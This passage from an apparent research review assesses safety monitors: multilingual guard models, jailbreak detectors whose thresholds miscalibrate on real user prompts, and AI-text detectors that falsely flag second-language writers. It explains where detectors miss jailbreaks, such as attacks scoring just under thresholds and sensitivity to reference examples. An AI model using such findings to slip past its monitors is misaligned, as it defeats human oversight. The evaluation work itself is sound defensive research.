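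Glider, a guard that scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points for 78 of the 180 answers. GPT-5-nano, prompted for a yes-or-no verdict, changed its verdict for about 27, averaged over three runs. Some of these changes may be random, because the averages don't show how often GPT-5-nano's verdict varies with the same policy. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by at least two points for only three answers.

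FlowJudge's scores were consistent, but they differed from those of an evaluator fluent in both languages. The evaluator gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave them 4.20 and 4.65, so it scored the Farsi answers higher although the evaluator found them worse. It did the same with GPT-4o's answers. FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, so the policy's language could make little difference.

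An English policy wasn't always the safer choice either. GPT-5-nano found violations in 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers with the English policy and in 3 with the Farsi one, while the human evaluator found none serious enough to fail. All the human scores come from one person, and deciding what counted as a failure was partly a matter of judgment. But the differences in results between the two policies don't depend on those scores, because the answers and the meaning of the policy stayed the same.

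The test also shows why local policies matter. A generic policy would probably allow a chatbot to suggest that someone contact their country's embassy, but this advice could endanger a political refugee.

### When a translation changes the question

A guard may miss more translated texts because it makes more mistakes or because the labels no longer fit the translations. In Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers checked translations from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with versions in nine other languages. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. "Drugs" had become "medicine", and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about drinking it secretly.

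A guard is right to let through the question about warming up a car, but the inherited label counts this as a miss. Of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, the native speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. If 4% of the harmful texts in a benchmark had become harmless in translation, a perfect guard would appear to miss 4% of them. An error of that size matters when comparing guards a few points apart, but it is too small to explain HaloGuard's 17.6-point increase in missed answers in Hindi, unless the Hindi translations are much worse than these.

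Correct translations can also change how serious a question seems. The native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large differences between languages. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how threatening the wording sounded. A request for someone's Social Security number, for instance, has no direct equivalent in some countries.

### Separating the language from the prompt

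Many multilingual studies report a chatbot's attack success. A higher rate in Bengali could mean that the chatbot is less safe in Bengali, that all chatbots are, or that a few prompts changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations with item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the chatbots are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The probability that chatbot j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

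P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The terms have these meanings:

- θⱼ is the chatbot's general safety, and δⱼL is how much safer or less safe that chatbot is in language L.
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for all chatbots and prompts.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, such as a mistranslation might cause.
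- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −1. The chatbot then responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, this falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in that language, the probability falls to 50%. Attack success would show only the overall drop from 88% to 50%, but in the model, most of that drop comes from the prompt.

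The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the rest, they assumed that most τ values are small and a few may be large. The estimates depend on these choices. When they changed the reference language from English, the set of 100 prompts with the largest τ changed considerably, though the old and new sets still overlapped far more than expected by chance.

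They fitted the model to 1.9 million responses from 16 chatbots, each run at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. In 22 of these, attacks succeeded more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Correcting for responses where the chatbot failed to understand the question changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so those failures explain little of the difference.

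The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only a few chatbots. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. When Zhang and colleagues counted each chatbot once, English was worst for 6 of 16. On a second dataset, English was worst for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok than on the first. So some chatbots do show the reversal, but which ones depends partly on the prompts.

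Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations produced some of the largest values, including 8.2 for the Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt. A benchmark's average can therefore be roughly right even when its most extreme results come from translation errors.

### Refusals by the protected model

These results measure the chatbots' own refusals, so they don't show whether guard models work better in one language than another. A researcher could study a guard with the same equation by substituting correct flags for safe responses, but would need a separate analysis of harmless texts to measure false alarms. Measuring attack success against the guard and chatbot together can't replace such a study, because if the chatbot refuses more often in Bengali, its refusals can hide the guard's additional misses in that language.

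*ROK-FORTRESS* gives further evidence that chatbots don't always refuse less outside English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 chatbots on 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. On short, direct requests, five closed models complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open models that weren't built for Korean complied 6.0 points more often. These results may not extend to Javanese or Swahili, which are much less well represented in training data than Korean.

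With elaborate framing, such as role-play, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English on a 0–100 scale. Red-teamers had refined that framing against English-centred models, and translation may have made it less effective. This seems the more likely explanation for the open models, since they were less safe in Korean than in English without the framing.

The detectors that score such experiments can also lose accuracy across languages. Lee and colleagues compared panels of three language models with human judgments of whether answers were harmful. The panel that did best on the original English tasks had an F1 of 0.882 there, but only 0.754 when both the language and the setting were Korean. The researchers therefore used a different panel, whose F1 ranged from 0.783 to 0.864 across the four combinations of language and setting.

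The chatbots also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English. A company that launches in Korea and counts only unanswered requests could blame its guard for the chatbot's refusals. It would have to log the guard's decisions separately to know which one to fix.

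## Thresholds set on curated prompts and applied to real users

A detector's false-positive rate can change even when the language and subjects stay the same, because the messages people type into a chatbot are messier than the instructions in a curated dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts that try to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal computations, with a perplexity filter for comparison, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

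### Reference examples and calibration examples

Two sets of examples affect whether such a detector flags a prompt x. The reference examples R shape its score, s(x; R), and the harmless calibration examples C set the threshold. For a false-positive budget α, the detector flags x if

s(x; R) > τ(R, C)

where τ(R, C) is the usual (1 − α) quantile of the scores of C. Changing C moves only the threshold. Changing R changes every score, including those of the calibration examples, so it usually moves the threshold too.

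The reference examples take a different form in each detector. For the linear probe, they are the training data. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would change to make that reply more likely. It scores the prompt by the gradient's cosine similarity to the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect compares the model's activations with a fixed direction that represents refusals.

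Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced the fourth detector, MTK. It stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious references that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one, and k is 10. r is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all harmless, and 8.5 if three malicious references are closer than any harmless one. An outlier detector fitted only to harmless prompts then gives a high score to any prompt whose ranks change unusually from layer to layer.

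Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. The alarming-word prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of MTK's harmless references, so the test on them probably favoured MTK.

### From Dolly to real users

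Tehabsim and colleagues first checked that they could roughly reproduce the original result. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK on Llama-2 caught 92.9% of one group of attacks and flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. They then applied the Dolly thresholds of all five detectors to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot. The table shows the share of these prompts that each detector flagged. The target was 5%.

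| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was again HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

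A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of these rates would exceed 5% by chance even if ToxicChat and Dolly contained the same kind of text. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that, and most were still too high to attribute to chance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The main exceptions are HiddenDetect's rates, most of which could be due to chance.

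The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain MTK's result either. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with the threshold set on Dolly.

Some of the supposedly harmless prompts may also have been attacks, since an automatic system labelled the WildChat prompts and could have missed some. Removing all prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed the results little, though this wouldn't remove harmful requests in plain language. But mislabelling would have to be very common to explain the whole excess. MTK flagged 20.0% of the WildChat prompts on Llama-2, and for its true false-positive rate to be 5%, about 16% of all the WildChat prompts would have to be attacks.

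The reference examples are part of the cause. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless references that MTK and the probe use, so these two detectors give other Dolly prompts especially low scores. A threshold based on those scores is too low for prompts from other sources. The references can't be the whole cause, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter exceeded the target on all four models without using Dolly as a reference.

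### When the calibration prompts come from other users

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same imperfect transfer with newer models and far more calibration data. Karne set thresholds for four guard models and several detectors that read the activations of Gemma-4-31B, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. With those thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similar set from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. 46% of the WildChat prompts are in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers where someone removed personal data. Either difference might affect the scores.

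Thresholds set on a public collection can also flag less of a company's own traffic than intended. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat for classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of these systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. They could have used somewhat lower thresholds within a strict 0.1% limit, and perhaps caught more attacks.

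Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found the largest change when they applied GradSafe to whole conversations, scoring every run of three user messages and keeping the highest score (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*). They chose a threshold using 183 harmless conversations written by a language model. It flagged 8.7% of those and 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The synthetic conversations were mostly two messages long, while the real ones were often much longer, which gave the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Some of the real ones also contained jailbreak templates. The difference therefore can't be attributed only to how real users write.

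GradSafe also became worse at ranking in this test, with AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.76, and changing the threshold can't fix that. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, GradSafe caught only 40% of the attacks.

### Resetting the threshold on real prompts

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead of 200 Dolly ones, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. Its detection rate also fell. The table gives results for Llama-2, averaged over twelve groups of attacks.

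| Detector | AUROC | Detection, Dolly threshold (5%) | Detection, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Detection, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.574 | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The second and third columns differ because the thresholds changed, not the detectors. MTK caught 96.5% of attacks only while blocking almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When it blocks harmless prompts at roughly the intended rate, it catches 57.0%. GradSafe's detection rate fell much less because its Dolly threshold had been only slightly too low on Llama-2. On Mistral, HiddenDetect's Dolly threshold had been too high, and resetting it raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

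At a 1% budget, the probe on Llama-3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector on the four models, 41.6%. MTK had the highest AUROC on Llama-3, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

The perplexity filter did better than MTK on Llama-2 at 1%, even though the filter's AUROC was close to chance. It caught every attack in one group, whose prompts contain improbable strings of text, and this group accounts for 8.3 points of the filter's 17.1% average. The filter would be almost useless to a company that mostly encountered fluent attacks.

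The averages give each group equal weight, although the groups range from 19 to 500 prompts. Results for a single group can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK detected 74% of one type of attack at a 1% false-positive rate. Across the twelve groups that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, MTK's average detection at the same false-positive rate was between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model.

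All the attacks were published prompts, and nobody had adapted them to evade these detectors. An attacker who knew which detector a company used could probably get more attacks past it. But a missed prompt doesn't always lead to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automatic grader had counted as harmful and found that only three gave help someone could act on.

### How a high AUROC can go with a low detection rate

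AUROC can be written as an average over attacks:

AUROC = (1/n) Σₐ (share of harmless prompts that score lower than attack a)

An attack that scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts adds 0.94 to this sum. But a threshold that allows 5% false positives is above the scores of 95% of harmless prompts, so the detector misses that attack.

This happened to MTK on Llama-2 with one group of 500 attacks. At the ToxicChat threshold, MTK flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and caught 11.4% of the attacks. At a slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it caught all 500. Converting these rates to counts gives the following distribution of scores.

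| Score | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the ToxicChat threshold | 27 | 57 |
| Between the two thresholds | 11 | 443 |
| Below the lower threshold | 462 | 0 |

Every attack scores higher than at least 462 of the 500 harmless prompts. The counts alone therefore place AUROC between about 0.93 and 0.95, and the measured value was 0.942. Yet 443 attacks fall just below the threshold. If both sets of scores had been normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 73%.

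In the extreme case, every attack scores just below the threshold, so the detector catches none of them. Each attack can still outscore a fraction 1 − α of the harmless prompts, where α is the false-positive budget, so AUROC can be as high as 1 − α. With a 1% budget, a detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and a detection rate of zero.

The miss on Llama-2 depends heavily on where the threshold falls, and another sample of calibration prompts might have set it low enough to catch most of the group. On Llama-3, MTK missed the same group more consistently, catching 0.2% with an AUROC of 0.918. HiddenDetect's AUROC for this group on Llama-3 was 0.090, which means it scored most of these attacks below most harmless prompts, so no threshold could make it useful.

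All 500 prompts in this group make the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts in the same form with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, almost the same as before. The problem also affected other groups and detectors. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of some sizeable group, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 for that group. Excluding the group discussed here still leaves nine such combinations.

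Karne found a similar gap on a newer model. A linear probe on Gemma-4-31B had an AUROC of 0.91 on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, but at the 1% WildChat threshold it caught 43% of them. Among the 340 requests that the model answered, it caught only 21%.

A fixed threshold can also stop working while AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, updated the underlying language model but kept the probe, its threshold and the test prompts the same. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058.

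### Changing the reference examples

Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations of datasets as MTK's references and concluded that it works well with all of them, with a mean AUROC of 0.880. But a fairly stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable detection. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determine the references, the sample of attacks and the outlier detector. Average AUROC varied little, but on Mistral the detection rate for one group of attacks ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they changed only the references.

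Among the 50 runs, the seeds in MTK's published settings gave the second-highest average AUROC for Llama-2 and the highest for the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the developers chose these seeds. Building MTK with new random references would probably give a somewhat lower AUROC than the published settings do.

Random changes don't show which references matter, so Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references deliberately. In one version, the replacements had the same form as the group of attacks that MTK often missed, but none appeared in the test. In a control version, the replacements were ordinary malicious prompts from the same source as the ones removed. After each change, the team refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate.

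| Model | Attacks measured | Original references | Ordinary replacements | Replacements like the missed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Missed group | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-2 | Other eleven groups | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | Missed group | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | Other eleven groups | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | Missed group | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Vicuna | Other eleven groups | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
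| Mistral | Missed group | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Mistral | Other eleven groups | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised detection of the missed group from almost nothing to 100%. Average detection of the other eleven groups fell by about six points on Llama-3 and seven on Vicuna. On Llama-2, the loss on the other groups was no larger than with ordinary replacements, so the new references may not have caused it. On Mistral, the change made MTK far worse at detecting the other groups and didn't help with the targeted one. A developer who adds examples of a recently missed attack should therefore remeasure detection of all the others.

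Adding malicious references can have very different effects because MTK flags unusual ranks and doesn't treat closeness to malicious references as a sign of danger in itself. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, the missed attacks had fewer malicious references ranked ahead of their nearest harmless references than ordinary harmless prompts did. Adding similar malicious references probably put some at the front of the list, making the ranks unusual enough for MTK to flag. On Mistral, the missed attacks already had more malicious references ahead than harmless prompts did, and MTK caught more of them to begin with.

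Even a few faulty references can affect the scores. The malicious half of the Llama-2 set contains three entries that are formatting errors, and these often ranked close to the missed attacks. Across 50 random sets of references, AUROC for the missed attacks rose with the number of these errors in the set (rank correlation 0.83). AUROC fell when Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the errors with ordinary malicious prompts, so part of MTK's apparent ability to rank the missed attacks came from the faulty entries.

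## AI-text detectors on unfamiliar subjects and second-language writers

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Schools, publishers and employers run them on work that people submit under their own names, so a false positive can lead to an accusation against someone who wrote the work themselves. By comparison, a false positive from a jailbreak detector leaves a user's query unanswered.

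Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that missing a machine-written text does little harm, while a falsely accused author has no easy way to prove they wrote the text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI-text detector returns only a verdict and a score, which nobody can check against evidence. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can point to the copied source.

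Many detectors estimate how predictable the wording is. If a language model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token after reading the ones before it, the perplexity of a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

The perplexity filters in earlier sections flagged text with unusually high perplexity, but AI-text detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, because language models tend to choose probable words. Some adjust for how predictable any text on the subject would be. Binoculars, for example, divides a text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Other detectors are classifiers fine-tuned on human and machine texts.

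### Leaving out one subject at a time

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard pretrained encoder, without adding special components. They used MAGE, a benchmark of 437,000 texts from ten domains, with machine text from 27 language models. On familiar domains, the detector had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80.1% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The best detector that MAGE's developers had reported did about as well, but it could process eight times as much of each text.

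Shen and colleagues then left out each domain in turn, trained a detector on the other nine, and tested it on 500 human and 500 machine texts from the one left out. The same language models generated the machine texts in every domain. Each domain contains both human and machine texts, so the detector couldn't learn that all texts from one source share a label, as Fomin's probes could. But the domains differ in genre and length as well as subject.

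The last column gives results after a repair described below.

| Domain left out | Content | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmv | Arguments on Reddit | 0.987 | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| squad | Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.975 | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| wp | Stories on Reddit | 0.971 | 55.2% | 83.2% |
| eli5 | Explanations on Reddit | 0.957 | 66.2% | 63.6% |
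| sci_gen | Scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| yelp | Reviews | 0.945 | 50.8% | 62.4% |
| tldr | Technology news | 0.933 | 62.6% | 75.0% |
| hswag | Everyday situations | 0.930 | 60.2% | 66.0% |
| roct | Very short stories | 0.865 | 37.4% | 53.2% |
| xsum | BBC news | 0.825 | 27.4% | 42.0% |
| Average | | 0.934 | 58.8% | 69.0% |

AUROC fell by only about 0.05 on average, while the detection rate fell by 21 points. These detection rates are optimistic because Shen and colleagues set each 1% threshold on the left-out domain itself.

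The scores give a better idea of what would happen with a threshold set in advance. Of the 5,000 human texts from left-out domains, 3,019 (60.4%) scored at least 0.95, so a school that accused only writers with scores that high would still wrongly accuse most of the people who wrote these texts. The false-positive rate must have been far lower on familiar domains, where the detector's average recall (the mean of its accuracy on human texts and on machine texts) was 89.2%. It therefore flagged at most 21.6% of human texts there at its ordinary cut-off, presumably 0.5.

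The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and 69% of these confident classifications were correct. Of the about 3,080 that were wrong, 3,019 were human texts labelled as machine-written.

On new domains, the detector scores human texts far too high for any ordinary threshold, and it also ranks texts less accurately. Refitting the threshold solves only the first problem. The average AUROC of 0.934 barely reflects that problem, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Shen and colleagues ran each test with only one random seed, so the figures for single domains could shift somewhat.

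### More training data and a few new examples

Shen and colleagues also tested whether training a detector on several benchmarks at once helps with an unfamiliar one. Besides MAGE, they used IntelLabs (peer reviews), FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five mixed domains). For each benchmark, the table gives the AUROC of a detector trained on that benchmark, the best detector trained on just one of the other three, and the best detector trained on all of the other three.

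| Test benchmark | Trained on it | Best single other source | Three other sources pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Training on pooled data matched or slightly beat the best single source on three benchmarks and did clearly worse on FAID. The gain on MIRAGE may come from using a larger network, since a smaller one trained on pooled data scored 0.827. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which single source is best, and pooling avoids the worst choices. On MAGE, FAID and MIRAGE, the detector still fell well short of its performance on familiar text. Whether pooling reduced false accusations is unknown, because Shen and colleagues report only AUROC for these tests. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts when the false-positive rate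 is kept low. The one trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

Of the detectors trained on a single dataset, the one trained on MIRAGE did best on IntelLabs, MAGE and FAID, even though MIRAGE's training set has only 1,000 texts. Half are human texts, and the other half are the same texts polished by GPT-3.5. Because both versions cover the same subject, a detector can't use subject to tell them apart, which may be why this one transferred better than detectors trained on much more data.

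The method in the domain table needs examples from the new domain. Shen and colleagues adapted a detector with ten human and ten machine texts, then combined the adapted detector's score with the original's. They write that this improved detection on all ten domains, but detection on eli5 fell from 66.2% to 63.6%. The adaptation moved many human texts towards a score of 0, which should reduce false accusations, though they don't report the size of the reduction at a fixed threshold.

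Detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar data, but there are exceptions. The MAGE detector caught 89.6% of machine texts in HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers, which is more than it caught on familiar MAGE domains. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found the usual drop when they trained five encoders on HC3 or on a second set of answers. All five had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on familiar data and did worse on unfamiliar data.

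Thresholds set on benchmarks also fail to transfer to ordinary web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that thresholds set to give a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark text gave higher rates on web text, although some machine-written text among the web pages may have inflated those rates.

### Essays by non-native English writers

Detectors can also be used on text from an unfamiliar population of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all the essays, so every flag was a false positive. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and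 at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

Liang and colleagues proposed that second-language writers use a narrower range of words and structures, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. To test the explanation further, they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which reduced the false-positive rate to 11.8%, and simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, which raised the rate to 56.7%.

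The second result is ambiguous because ChatGPT rewrote the simplified essays, and a detector could reasonably flag its wording. The first result is harder to explain that way, since ChatGPT also rewrote those essays and the detectors flagged fewer of them. So vocabulary clearly affected these detectors. But the comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of a second language, because the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and their writers also differed from the American pupils in age, country and assignment. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

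### Larger tests with newer detectors

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, repeated the comparison with 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Schools had classified the writers of 10,664 essays as English-language learners. All the pupils wrote persuasive essays, which makes the groups more comparable than those in the 2023 study. Twelve of 16 detectors gave learners' essays a higher average score, but most of the gaps were small.

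The table shows nine of the detectors. The AUROC comes from a separate test on similar essays and machine-written ones. A positive gap means that learners' essays scored higher.

| Detector | AUROC | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | +0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | +0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | +0.010 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.829 | +0.019 |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | +0.016 |
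| RADAR | 0.706 | −0.006 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | +0.180 |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | +0.135 |

Only Ghostbuster, DeTeCtive and ZipPy had gaps above 0.05. All three were poor at recognising machine-written essays, and DeTeCtive and ZipPy did worse than chance. Across all 16 detectors, those with a higher AUROC tended to show less bias (correlation −0.49) over the four characteristics studied: gender, race, learner status and economic disadvantage.

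These results make the 56-point difference of 2023 look unusual, but they don't rule out unfairness at a strict threshold. Stowe and colleagues set each threshold where false positives and misses were about equally common. The published precision and recall imply that Binoculars, for instance, flagged about 12% of the human essays in the benchmark. A school would need a much stricter threshold, and groups with similar average scores can still differ greatly among the few highest scores.

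Seven detectors flagged learners who weren't White more often than other pupils, but only one did so for White learners. Stowe and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly on learners who aren't White. Sample size may explain part of the difference. Only 1,221 essays were by White learners, compared with 9,443 by other learners, and a gap of the same size is harder to confirm in a smaller group.

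Human review of flagged essays may not help much. Three experts who judged a mixture of human essays and continuations written by Claude were right 45% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, also found mostly small differences. They ran four open detectors on about 4,000 essays by learners and 4,000 by other pupils. Every detector had a lower F1 on the learners' essays, by 1 to 13 points. They don't report false-positive rates, and their essays come from one of the collections that Stowe and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

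According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than 300 words, the recommended minimum for its detector. That would matter for short-answer questions, but Turnitin was reporting on its own product. Autistic writers may also be affected, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

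### Whether better English lowers the score

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared texts by non-native authors before and after native speakers edited them. The texts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. More than 100,000 pairs dated from 2018 to 2022, so AI wrote little or none of them.

The false-positive rates of 13 detectors on the unedited texts from that period ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Park and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold throughout. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 mainly has the wrong threshold, and would probably flag native writers too. The study included no native writers, so it can't show a difference in false-positive rates between them and second-language writers.

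The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. Editing reduced the false-positive rate of a classifier trained on MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. Another table in the paper shows changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes. The decrease fits Liang and colleagues' explanation, while the increase suggests that correcting mistakes can make a text more predictable, since mistakes are improbable too.

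*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. A fine-tuned ELECTRA detector, with its threshold set to catch 90% of machine texts, flagged about 0.1% of exam essays by learners of English as machine-written, compared with 8.0% of formal essays by native-speaking students. Correcting the grammar of a learner's essay raised its detector score by 0.15 to 0.21. Smirnov concludes that the detector penalises typical, polished prose rather than non-native English.

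Both explanations can be right. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable and mistakes make it less so, and which effect is stronger will depend on the writer's proficiency and the detector. The TOEFL essays may have been more carefully prepared than the exam essays in Smirnov's test. A fairer comparison would have native and non-native writers of several proficiency levels answer the same question at the same length.

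The studies by Stowe, Basu, Park and their colleagues did not cover the current commercial detectors that many institutions buy. Kirichenko summarises a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas that included some. In that audit, open detectors flagged up to 78% of human texts as machine-written. When the auditors limited false positives to 0.5%, only one commercial detector still caught machine text.

### An average that hides one group

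Suppose a university tests a detector on 10,000 human-written essays, 9,000 by native speakers and 1,000 by second-language writers. The detector flags 18 of the first group and 82 of the second. The overall false-positive rate is 1%, as intended, but the rate is 0.2% for native speakers and 8.2% for second-language writers, who are therefore 41 times as likely to be falsely flagged.

If a group makes up a share w of all writers and has a false-positive rate F₁, while everyone else has a rate F₂, the overall rate is

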